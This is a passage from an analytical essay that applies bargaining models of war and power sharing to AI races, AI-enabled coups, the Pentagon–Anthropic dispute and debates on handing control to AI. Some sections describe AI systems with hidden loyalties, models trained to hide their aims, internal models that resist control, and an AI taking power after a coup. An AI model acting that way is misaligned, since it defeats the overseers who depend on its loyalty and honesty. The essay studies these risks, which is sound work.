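The earlier example shows why this middle ground is dangerous. Suppose side 2 puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 50 percent, so it would not start a war. Now suppose it can delay side 1's project by a year through sabotage that has no downside for side 2 unless war follows. It would accept up to about a 9 percent risk of war for the delay. It might face the same choice a year later, and five attempts at that risk would have a 38 percent chance of leading to war.

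Mueller explains why retaliation may not deter such attacks. A country would notice a missile strike on its data centres, but it might not be able to prove who had corrupted a model or sabotaged a power supply. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI sector in return might also fail, because a state that is losing the race may welcome equal damage to both sides.

Better sabotage would not solve this problem. If Debs and Monteiro's conclusion about more effective strikes holds for AI, easier and more effective sabotage would discourage some bids for dominance, but a larger share of attacks would hit projects that were never part of such a bid. A spoiled training run does much less harm than an invasion, so a state might tolerate these errors, but only if the victim also saw the attack as limited.

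### Games of sabotage and resilience

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium both sides sabotage each other. Root then adds AI "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the situation less stable.

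In the first game, each side is tempted to sabotage the other from the start, even without an expected shift in power. Like Fearon's gunslingers, neither can commit not to attack. The effect of repeated play is more surprising, because repetition often makes cooperation easier in a prisoner's dilemma. Root's result is closer to Powell's finding that rivals who care more about the future may be more willing to fight, although the two models differ.

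The games' results depend on assumed payoffs, so they do not establish that sabotage is likely. If Mazarr is right that neither government currently sees the race this way, the real payoffs may differ from those in the first game. When Root adds shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or systems that escape human control, the two states may have reason to cooperate in limiting the spread of AI. This fits Fearon's view that the weapons AI could give terrorists are a greater danger than any advantage it could give a great power.

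Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, propose making attacks less useful instead of threatening more of them. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr similarly recommends spreading out AI facilities, protecting them better and promising not to attack a rival's AI programme.

MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage, whereas resilience makes sabotage less likely to succeed. A rival that expects sabotage to fail has less reason to try it on weak suspicion, so there should be fewer mistaken strikes. But the threat of a strike also does less to restrain a state that really is trying to dominate the others. Whether resilience is better on balance depends largely on how likely AI is to give one state a decisive advantage. If Fearon is right that this is unlikely, the threat of sabotage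 has little to prevent, and resilience is clearly better. If he is wrong, rivals have good reason to fear a state whose AI programme nobody can stop.

Building resilience also takes time, and rivals can watch it happen. A government that sees data centres moving underground may conclude that sabotage could work for only a few more years. Spare capacity and better ways of tracing attacks might cause less alarm than a sudden effort to make the whole industry invulnerable. Mueller considers the ability to trace covert attacks especially valuable, because it makes retaliation more credible without threatening a state that has not attacked.

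## Domestic factions that expect AI to decide who rules

An AI system that could overpower a rival state could also overpower people at home. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this point in *The Manhattan Trap* against proposals that the United States should race to build superintelligence. They argue that if such a system gave the country a decisive military advantage, it would also give the people who controlled it more domestic power than democratic checks and balances could contain. The United States could therefore lose the liberal democracy it had raced to protect, even if it won the race.

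Politicians, generals and company leaders who expect AI to decide who rules, and who expect a rival to control it, are in the position of a declining state. They may prefer to act while they still have a chance of winning. The writers who worry most about AI's effect on domestic politics do not use Powell's model, so any link between their concerns and the model is an inference.

### Coups with fewer people

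Coups have always needed some soldiers to follow the plotters, others to stay in their barracks, and officials to keep working for whoever wins. The Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by relying on advanced AI instead of on many people. The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and weapons development, which was well beyond any system that existed in April 2025.

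The most visible danger is AI that obeys one leader. Even dictators depend on people who may refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly, and a leader who replaced those people with obedient AI would no longer face that risk. Leaders may want such systems even if they are not planning a coup. A president can argue that the armed forces already answer to him, and a chief executive can argue that extra ethical limits would make engineering tools less productive. Forethought expects the least scrutiny in a crisis, when few people will ask what a military system should do if the president's orders conflict with the law.

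An AI system could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve a ministry or an army while serving the person who arranged its training. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company would be best placed to do this, especially once AI does most of the company's research and few employees remain to notice. By 2025, researchers had already trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought considered that deception basic and easy to discover.

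Finally, a few people might have access to capabilities that nobody else can match. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, and AI that improves AI could turn a short lead into a long one. Companies may also have good safety reasons to keep their most dangerous models from the public. Inside a company, most employees may lose access to the best models while the chief executive keeps it.

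These dangers would create different bargaining problems. If a government openly replaces soldiers with AI that obeys the president, the president's rivals can see the change coming and estimate when it will matter. Hidden loyalties are more like the secret weapons programmes in Debs and Monteiro's model. A company that has hidden nothing would struggle to prove it, and might suffer because a rival suspects it anyway. If only a few people have access to advanced AI, everyone else may know they are behind without knowing how far.

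A leader's own allies also have reason to fear AI. Forethought points out that someone who seized power could later replace even his closest supporters with it. He might promise to keep them, but he would have no reason to once he stopped needing them, and they can foresee this. Generals may therefore resist the systems that would make a coup easy, or turn on a leader who insists on them. This conclusion follows from Boix and Svolik's point that no one can guarantee a dictator's bargains with his allies, though Forethought does not draw it.

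### What each faction could gain or lose

Forethought names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to plot such a coup. Opposition parties are less likely to stage one, but they could lose a great deal from it. The fears and responses in the table are inferences from the bargaining models.

| Faction | What advanced AI could give it | What it might fear | What it could do beforehand |
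|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Officials and forces that do not refuse orders | A company or army command with capabilities the government cannot match | Purge commanders, or take over or exclude an AI company |
| Armed forces | The ability to hold the capital with fewer soldiers | Replacement by systems that answer only to the head of state | Block those systems, or stage a coup |
| Opposition | Cheaper expertise and organisation, if AI spreads widely | A government that no longer has to risk elections | Use courts, legislation and protest |
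| AI company leaders | Exclusive access to the strongest models | A government takeover, or a rival company's lead | Keep models internal, or lobby for rules that protect their position |

In Powell's terms, decisive AI would raise Δ, the expected shift in power. It could also reduce d, the fraction of value that a fight destroys, because whoever had the AI could take over quickly and without bloodshed. The advantage of striking first, f, is probably large between rivals in the same capital, as it was for Kabila and Kabarebe.

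AI's effect on δ, the weight on the next period, is less clear. Forethought warns that AI could let the leaders of a coup stay in power indefinitely. That would weaken one objection to Powell's model, that real fights rarely settle a dispute for good. A faction that expects permanent exclusion from power also has more reason to think about the distant future than one that expects to be back in office in four years, even though AI does not make politicians more patient.

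### Why it matters who will control the AI

Suppose a president and an army command are equally strong, so each would win a fight with probability 0.5. The army expects the president to control decisive AI by next year, which would reduce the army's probability of winning to 0.05. The shift in power, Δ, is then 0.45. Powell's condition for patient rivals is Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of the state's value that a fight would destroy. Under this condition, no deal can stop the army from striking if d is less than about 31 percent.

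If d is 0.2, the army can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 per period from fighting now. Once the president has the AI, he can get 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 per period by force, so he can credibly promise the army at most 0.24. With δ at 0.9, the army does better by fighting now, which is worth 4.00, than by waiting, which is worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.24 = 3.16. The same calculation would apply to a party that has just lost an election and expects the winner to fill the army and police with obedient AI before the next one.

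Now suppose that the army and the president are equally likely to control the AI. The army's chance of winning a later fight will be either 0.95 or 0.05, which averages 0.5. The expected shift is zero, so an army that cares only about the average result has no preventive motive. An army that dislikes risk would also do better to wait. If the two sides later split the surplus from peace evenly, the army will get 0.86 or 0.14 per period, while a fight now would leave it with 0.80 or nothing.

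Beliefs about who will benefit from AI therefore matter more than the belief that AI is powerful. Making the AI more decisive has no effect if each side is equally likely to control it. With d still at 0.2, a very patient army has an unavoidable reason to strike only if it thinks the president has more than a 78 percent chance of controlling the AI. Mutual pessimism is dangerous because both sides would have a reason to strike if each were 80 percent sure that the other would control the AI, even though they could not both be right.

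Neither Powell nor Forethought makes these calculations, but Forethought hopes for an agreement on similar grounds. It argues that leaders who do not know which of them will be able to seize power all have an interest in making it hard for anyone to do so. The calculations suggest that this interest will not last. Once one faction has a clear lead, it has less reason to accept limits, and its rivals have more reason to fear it. An agreement should therefore be easiest to reach while the outcome is still in doubt.

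Factions that are uncertain who will benefit can still have a motive to strike first, because a large enough first-strike advantage can prevent a deal even when Δ is zero. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that efforts to prevent AI-enabled power grabs could "trigger a scramble for power", because people who think that everyone else is trying to gain control may try to seize it first. The guide does not name anyone who has reacted in this way.

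80,000 Hours also gives reasons to expect a smaller shift. AI that improves AI may produce only modest gains, which would let slower developers catch up. Commercial competition may give ordinary people access to ever better models, and existing regulation may stop a few companies from misusing theirs. If AI reduced the army's chance of winning only from 0.5 to 0.4, Δ would be 0.1, and a deal would be possible as long as the fight would destroy at least about 9 percent of the state's value.

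A faction that strikes early may also unite everyone else against it. Suppose that parliament, the police and most of the public would side with the president if the army attacked him, and that this would reduce the army's chance of winning today from 0.5 to 0.2. Fighting would then be worth 0.16 per period to the army, less than the 0.24 that the president could credibly leave it later. The expected shift in power no longer makes a strike unavoidable once the army's chance today falls below 0.30. For this to deter the army, it has to expect the public to side with the president, but the public does not have to be strong enough to win by itself.

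80,000 Hours argues that most powerful people would lose if someone else took over, so they have good reason to prevent it. This is probably the best argument against expecting a scramble. However, the army in the example strikes for the same reason, to prevent the president from taking over. Factions that all fear losing power can mount a common defence if each trusts the others to act in time, but a faction without that trust may act alone.

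### When a ruler no longer needs a strong rival

AI could also change the coup–civil war trap. In the earlier example of a strong rival, sharing power was worth 0.525 to the ruler. Excluding the rival was worth only 0.316, because a rebellion would probably follow and would have a 60 percent chance of success.

Suppose that AI helps the ruler find and defeat rebels, so that a rebellion succeeds only 10 percent of the time and destroys only 10 percent of what the government is worth. If the excluded rival still rebels with probability 0.9, exclusion is worth

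0.1 + 0.9 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.829

The ruler now excludes the rival. Even a rival that could rule out a coup could not count on keeping its old share, because giving it 30 percent of the benefits would leave the ruler with only 70 percent. This inference comes from the earlier example, not from Roessler, who did not write about AI.

The lower chance of a successful rebellion matters more here than the lower damage. If the damage stayed at 40 percent but the rebels' chance fell to 10 percent, exclusion would be worth 0.586, still more than sharing. If the damage fell to 10 percent but the rebels kept their 60 percent chance, exclusion would be worth only 0.424, and the ruler would keep sharing power. With damage at 40 percent, the ruler switches to exclusion once the rebels' chance falls below about 21 percent.

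The rival can foresee this. If it rebels before the ruler has the AI, it can expect 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 per period. Afterwards the ruler could secure 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 by force, which leaves the rival at most 0.19. With δ at 0.9, rebelling now is worth 3.60 to the rival, while waiting is worth at most 2.71. A rival with a secure place in the government today may therefore rebel because it expects to lose that place later. The balance of threats that Roessler and Ohls think sustains power sharing could break down before the AI arrives.

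This result depends on the ruler having much better AI than the rival. If both had similar systems, a rebellion might be as likely to succeed as before. The result also applies more easily to a government that rules through armed allies than to an elected one. A prime minister who wants to exclude a rival party has to win votes and obey courts, and cheaper policing does not by itself remove those limits.

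### Deterrence without nuclear weapons

Fearon expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting weaker states, but domestic factions have no protection as reliable. An army may hold the country's nuclear weapons, but few people would believe a threat to use them on the country's own capital. The closest domestic equivalents are soldiers who refuse to fire, officials who resign and workers who strike, because they make it harder to rule people who object.

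AI threatens these restraints more directly than it threatens nuclear deterrence. A ruler can escape the effects of a general strike just by no longer needing the workers, while escaping nuclear retaliation is extremely hard. Forethought and 80,000 Hours both expect strikes and civil disobedience to become less effective if AI can do the work. Forethought adds that a government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less economic reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as often happens in countries that depend on oil revenue. In Fearon's account of elections, a defeated government leaves office because it fears mass protest, so the same changes could weaken its reason to leave.

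AI might be decisive in a domestic power struggle even if it is not decisive against other states. Katzke and Futerman say that AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other states' nuclear deterrents. A president confronting his own parliament or army does not have to overcome a nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman argue that power abroad would bring power at home, but they do not ask whether much weaker AI might bring power at home first.

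Domestic takeovers, such as Pakistan's in 1999, can also destroy much less than wars. If a fight for control of the state destroyed only 5 percent of its value, a Δ slightly over 0.05 would prevent a deal between patient rivals. Since shifts of that size must be common in politics, this seems to predict frequent coups even in established democracies, where they are rare.

The model can explain this because a faction can lose only the strength it has. An opposition party with a 2 percent chance of seizing power by force can lose at most those 2 percentage points. If a later fight would be as destructive as one today, the party has an unavoidable reason to fight only when the fight would destroy less than about 2 percent of the state's value. The same applies to an AI company with no soldiers. Forethought writes that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic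 institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A coup there has a poor chance of success, however little it would destroy. Loyal military AI could raise that chance for whoever controlled it, and then it would matter much more that a coup destroys little.

Factions may also deter each other through mutual dependence. An AI company needs electricity, chips and a legal right to operate, and a government that uses its models needs the company's engineers. This can give each side a reason to keep dealing with the other. But the company loses this protection once the government has another supplier, as does the government once the company no longer needs what the state controls.

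### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest recent clash between a government and an AI company concerns how the US Defense Department may use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

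Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

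Both sides had reason to worry about what the other might do later. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would protect Anthropic less if the law changed or the department interpreted it more loosely. Anthropic could not easily prove that it would never alter Claude to enforce its own limits. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's decision by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" in a way that would stop it from doing work that the department considered necessary and covered by the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

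This resembles a ruler excluding an ally he cannot trust, but the documented motives are narrower. The department feared that a supplier's product might fail it. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California found a different motive in an August ruling on a separate designation. The judge called that designation "unlawful retaliation" and did not consider the company's products a meaningful threat to national security. Neither motive is about who will govern the United States. The dispute shows that a government may exclude an AI company because it distrusts what the company might do later, but it is weak evidence that anyone was trying to prevent an AI-enabled coup.

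Anthropic's litigation is better evidence that courts still matter. The company challenged both designations, won one case and lost the other, and said after the loss that it was considering further review. A company that can sometimes beat the government in court has a reason to wait, much like a party that can win the next election.

Some people want the government to go further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) argues that a technology he calls a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of "oligarchs". This is close to a preventive argument, but it is one commentator's opinion, not a government plan. Such demands also have other motives. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or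 public ownership, in the name of goals such as safety, protecting jobs and sharing wealth.

Nationalisation would still shift power, from company leaders to whoever ran the government's AI project. Forethought advises against putting all advanced AI development into a single project unless other risks make it necessary, because rivals and auditors would find it much harder to check that project's work. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so. Nationalisation or closer oversight may therefore alarm the opposition even if it reassures the president.

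### Models that stay inside the company

In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep their strongest future models for internal use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to publicly present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

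This is close to the exclusive access that Forethought described 19 months earlier, when it predicted that companies would withhold their most powerful capabilities for safety reasons. Safety is also the main motive Mills reports. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to seize power. Employees did distrust their executives, but they feared the executives would put profit before safety. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

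A good motive would only partly reassure rivals. A company that keeps a model internal to protect the public still has the model, and its leaders or their successors may later want to use it differently. Outsiders cannot be sure of the company's intentions, just as the allies in Roessler's account could not be sure of each other's.

Secrecy also makes it harder to know when a shift will come. A faction that knew when a rival's AI would become decisive could wait until shortly before that date, as Bashir did in Sudan, and bargain in the meantime. If the strongest models are secret, the faction has to guess how long it can safely wait. It may strike at a company that was far from a decisive advantage, or notice a real advantage too late to respond.

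However, a model that its developers cannot control is a poor tool for a coup. 80,000 Hours notes that people who want power may hesitate to rely on AI that might turn on them. If the reports from inside the companies are right, this risk should discourage anyone there who understands it, but not a plotter who wrongly thinks the AI is loyal. Forethought suggests that such a plotter's coup might succeed for a time before the AI took power for itself.

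### Promises not to hand over power

A day later, Axios published a second report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). It reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also described a slide, several years old and revealed through lawsuits, that summed up the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

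The employees' view is about who should rule in the long run, and the report does not describe a plan to take power before someone else does. The slide comes closer to suggesting such a plan, but it does not show who would control the box, and an old product presentation is weak evidence of what the company intends now. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

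Amodei rejected the report the same day. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). In February, he had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. These statements are compatible if he meant tasks such as driving rather than government, but the two may be hard to separate, since a system that decides how to respond to a pandemic is both doing a life-critical task and governing.

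Leaders at rival companies made similar promises. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worried that talk of giving up decisions would feed a public and political backlash. Fear of a backlash gives a company a reason to promise restraint whether or not it means to keep the promise.

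Many people in the industry seem to think that such promises will matter little. In a lecture later published as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that AI will take over the running of society a "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this expectation because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone. He did not want this outcome, but he preferred it to his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

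Such resignation does not fit the preventive motive well. A declining state attacks because it thinks it can still change the outcome. Someone who thinks AI will rule whatever anyone does has nothing to gain by striking first, and no human rival to fear if nobody controls the AI. The danger is greater among people who also expect an AI system to end up in charge but think that whoever builds it first will choose its values. They have a reason to stop a rival from building it first.

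There is only poor evidence on how common these beliefs are. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI. Even if accurate, this estimate would be weak evidence of what politicians and generals believe, and they have more means of striking first. It also doesn't measure what the supporters think about acting before someone else does.

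Williams does not believe Amodei's denial, partly because other leaders at Anthropic have spoken more explicitly in favour of a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, instead argues that most AI companies know a handover would be unwelcome but have no better plan. He thinks the alternatives people suggest are all either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

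The complaint about unstable alternatives is closer to a commitment problem than the doubt about Amodei's honesty is. Amodei could be sincere and still be unable to give a rival faction the assurance it needs, because he cannot bind his successors or promise what a government would do with Claude if it took over the company.

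## What makes a promise of restraint credible

A remedy for a commitment problem has to lastingly reduce what the rising side will be able to take by force, because good intentions cannot solve the problem. The reduction can be small. In the earlier example, side 1 avoided a war by destroying some of its weapons.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Rulers often try to reassure rivals by giving them money or jobs. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* that this amounts to power sharing only if the rival gains some way to punish the ruler for stopping. In Saudi Arabia, citizens get well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics. The jobs give them no power over the king, who could withdraw the jobs without facing a stronger opponent than before. Such payments make rivals more willing to wait, but they do not change what the ruler can take from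 them later.

Institutions can give a rival leverage over whoever made the promise. After the revolution of 1688, the English Parliament approved budgets for one year at a time, and the old budget did not continue if Parliament refused a new one. The Crown therefore had to return every year to the people it had made promises to. Courts can also enforce a deal if ignoring them would seriously hurt the ruler, for instance by driving investors away.

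However, the rulers who most need to make a believable promise often lack institutions to hold them to it. Meng and colleagues call this a Catch-22. When Sudan's army removed Bashir in 2019, it promised elections within 39 months, but no court or parliament could force it to hold them. The army took full control in another coup in 2021.

Powell modelled this difficulty in a later paper. Suppose that a permanent share of the budget would be worth 5 to a rival and a revolt would be worth 3. Once the rival accepts the share, the ruler can try to undo the deal and leave the rival with nothing. The rival will accept only if such an attempt would succeed less than 40 percent of the time. If institutions are too weak to keep the chance of success below that level, the ruler cannot secure peace by offering this share, even if he is willing to pay it.

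Strong institutions can cause the opposite problem, because a small concession may grow into a large one. Fearon and the economist Patrick Francois studied elites who hand power to an elected government but first write a constitution that protects their privileges. Voters will respect the constitution as long as the elite could still stage a coup. After years out of power, though, the elite may lose its influence over the army, and voters can then rewrite the rules. An elite that foresees this may refuse to give up power. Fearon and Francois's case is Myanmar, where the 2008 constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army. In 2021, after its party had badly lost a second election, the army took power back while it still could.

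*Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) finds surprisingly little evidence that legislatures help dictators keep their promises. Limits on rulers may matter more than seats in a legislature or cabinet. In *Engineering Democracy?* (2026), which covers 155 countries from 1975 to 2015, power sharing that constrained those in office had the most consistent positive effect on the quality of democracy, while power sharing that brought more groups into government had no clear effect. This fits the distinction between benefits and power, since a cabinet seat may give a group benefits without power. But the study did not measure whether rivals kept their deals, and limits on rulers are part of what most people mean by a good democracy.

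Where institutions are too weak to hold a ruler to a promise, a rival can protect its share of power with weapons. A ruler can appoint a rival as defence minister, or let former rebels keep their arms or join the national army. In Iraq, the Kurdish Peshmerga militia made it harder for the government in Baghdad to take back the autonomy it had granted. It also helped the Kurds run their region almost as a separate state after the wars of 1991 and 2003, when Baghdad was weak.

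The militia's double role is an example of the threat-enhancing effect, and Meng and colleagues think power-sharing deals without this danger are rare. Paine cites Chad, where a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among three warring factions. Hissène Habré, the defence minister, used his troops to attack the government and captured the capital in 1982.

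Weapons and institutions can also work together to make a promise credible. In a model by the economist Roger Myerson, a ruler depends on supporters who each fear that he will not pay them. If they can meet in a court or parliament, they will all learn when he cheats one of them, and they can all abandon him. The ruler gains from allowing these meetings because they make his promises believable. In Fearon's account, elections similarly show everyone at once that a ruler has broken the rules.

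### When a ruler will accept a stronger rival

Meng and colleagues list three conditions for a ruler to share power. The rival must be able to hurt him if he refuses and willing to leave him in office if he agrees, and the ruler must prefer a smaller share of power to a fight.

Cameroon's first president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, met the first condition because he took office without broad support and was easy to overthrow, so he had to share power before he could consolidate it. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire had led a mass independence movement, so other politicians could not credibly threaten him, and he governed with few constraints. A rival can also hurt a ruler by leaving. In medieval Europe, merchants could hide or move their wealth, and many kings gave towns seats in parliament in return for taxes on trade.

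Researchers disagree about how often the second condition holds. Roessler argues that rulers' promises are so unreliable that a rival inside the government remains dangerous, while Meng argues in other work that sharing power can make the rival secure enough to stop plotting. Both can be right about different countries, but Meng and colleagues admit that nobody has explained well why promises are more believable in some regimes than in others.

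Paine worked out the third condition. Let Δp be the amount by which sharing power raises the rival's chance of winning a revolt, from p₀ to p. In his model the ruler makes the offers, so he gives the rival only what it could win by force. If he shares power, he keeps 1 − p(1 − d). If he refuses, the rival revolts from its weaker position, and he can expect (1 − p₀)(1 − d). He therefore shares power only if

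Δp(1 − d) ≤ d

This reverses Powell's condition for patient rivals. Here the concession itself causes the shift in power, and the ruler may prefer to fight rather than make it.

Paine illustrates the model with a revolt that would destroy a quarter of the benefits and succeed 60 percent of the time if the ruler refused to share power. If sharing power would raise the rival's chance of success to 80 percent, the ruler shares, because he keeps 40 percent of the benefits by sharing and can expect 30 percent from facing a revolt. If sharing would raise the rival's chance to 95 percent, he would keep only 29 percent by sharing, so he prefers to face the revolt.

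This leaves both sides worse off. If the rival could promise to bargain as though its chance were still 80 percent, it would get 0.60 instead of the 0.45 it can expect from revolting, and the ruler would get 0.40. But the weaker side now has its own commitment problem, because a rival with a 95 percent chance has no reason to settle for 0.60.

Paine also considers rulers who can go back on a deal later. The rival's new strength still makes an attack more tempting, but it also gives the ruler fewer opportunities to take back what he gave. Sharing power can keep the peace if this protection outweighs the temptation and the ruler is still willing to share. Strengthening the rival therefore does not always make either of them safer. In a related model, Paine finds that raising a weak rival to moderate strength can bring the ruler down sooner.

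Facing dangerous enemies often doesn't make a ruler more willing to share power. *The Dictator’s Power‐Sharing Dilemma* (Paine 2020) explains that a rival strong enough to be dangerous outside the government may also be dangerous inside it. Paine thinks Angola's rulers faced such rivals at independence. The country's factions had built no joint institutions that could have restrained a coup, and the faction that won control preferred decades of civil war to letting its rivals into the capital.

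In Nigeria, by contrast, officers from a minority group were already well placed in the army at independence, so the government tolerated them even though it saw them as rivals. Excluding them would probably have provoked a coup or a rebellion.

A threat from the general population can lower or raise the share a ruler must give the elite, depending on what the elite expects from a popular government. Suppose a coup by the elite would succeed half the time and destroy a fifth of the benefits. Without a popular movement, the ruler has to give the elite a share of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Now suppose a movement would take power with probability 0.5 if the ruler and the elite fought or split, but only 0.1 if they stayed united. By the formula in an earlier draft, *The Dictator’s Powersharing Dilemma* (2019), an elite that would lose everything under the movement accepts 0.22, while an elite that expects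 to do just as well under the movement demands 0.44.

A common enemy makes a deal more credible only when both partners expect to suffer if the enemy wins. Malaysian businessmen feared communism and white South Africans feared majority rule, and in both countries the threat from below held the regime together. An elite that does not expect to suffer resembles the Egyptian army in 2011, which sided with the protesters against President Mubarak.

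Fighting a common enemy for years may have a more lasting effect. Regimes founded by rebels tend to last a very long time, and Meng and Paine attribute this to how rebels fight in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*. A rebel leader has to give his commanders real control over troops to win. By the time they take the capital, the leader and his commanders have dealt with each other long enough to trust that a division of power will hold.

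This would help explain why Kabila's partnership with his Rwandan backers failed so quickly, since their campaign lasted only a few months. Chad fits less well, because Habré and Déby had fought side by side before 1982 and their alliance still ended in an attempted coup seven years later, which suggests that a shared war may only delay the commitment problem.

### Guarantees from outside

The hardest moment for any such deal is when armed groups have to disband. Walter (1997) found in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended in negotiated settlements, compared with 20 percent of civil wars. Formal peace talks took place in 17 of the 41 civil wars she studied, and all but one produced at least a ceasefire agreement. This counts against the usual explanation for the gap, which was that the sides in a civil war hate each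 other too much to compromise.

Walter argues that states can make peace and keep their armies, so each can still defend itself if the other breaks the agreement. The sides in a civil war, however, have to merge into one state and give up their separate forces before they know whether the new government will protect them. In Powell's terms, the advantage of striking first, f, grows as the two sides disarm, because an attack may meet little resistance.

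Disarming step by step does not remove the danger, because each side knows that it will eventually be unable to defend itself and that its opponent only has to wait until then. Walter adds that even a plan that is 95 percent safe may look unacceptable to people who would be killed if it failed. New courts and police cannot reassure them either, because former fighters from both sides will run those institutions.

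An outside power can help by promising to punish whoever attacks during this period. This lowers the expected gain from breaking the agreement. The promise only has to last until the new institutions work. Walter argues that the outsider must have its own reasons to care about the outcome, have enough force to defeat a violator, and visibly signal that it will use that force. The Anya-Nya rebels in Sudan delayed signing a peace agreement until the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, personally guaranteed their safety.

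In her data, talks always succeeded when an outsider agreed to enforce the settlement and usually failed without such a guarantee. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* notes that only two of her eight successful settlements lacked a guarantee. Together these figures imply that all six talks with a guarantee led to settlements, compared with only two of the other eleven.

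Six cases are too few to show that guarantees always work, and outsiders may prefer to guarantee settlements that would have held anyway. Walter accepts part of this point, since she thinks a guarantee helps only when both sides already want an alternative to war. The Central American study raises the question of whether a guarantee has to be backed by force. Peace held in El Salvador after the 1992 settlement, although the United Nations sent observers and police rather than an army ready to fight either side.

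Rwanda shows how a guarantee can fail. United Nations peacekeepers arrived to support a settlement signed in 1993. When extremists killed ten Belgian soldiers in April 1994, Belgium withdrew its troops, and the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270 as the genocide spread. No outside power had enough at stake to stay and fight. The case supports Walter's conditions, but it also shows that counting signed guarantees can overstate how much protection the sides have.

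Such guarantees would help little in the most worrying AI cases. An outside power can restrain only a side weaker than itself, and no state could credibly promise to punish the United States or China for using AI against a rival or domestic opponents. This is an inference from Walter's conditions, since she wrote about civil wars in much weaker states.

### Restraint by the rising side

If nobody else can enforce a promise, the rising side has to bind itself. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could do this if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way against every other state indefinitely. They are not sure such an advantage is possible. They want to convince rivals that the United States would not use the advantage to threaten their survival, so that the rivals have less reason to attack first.

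A promise not to use advanced AI to dominate rivals may be hard to believe for two reasons. A penalty that looks large today may not deter a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The people who make the promise may also leave office, or want different things once domination becomes easy.

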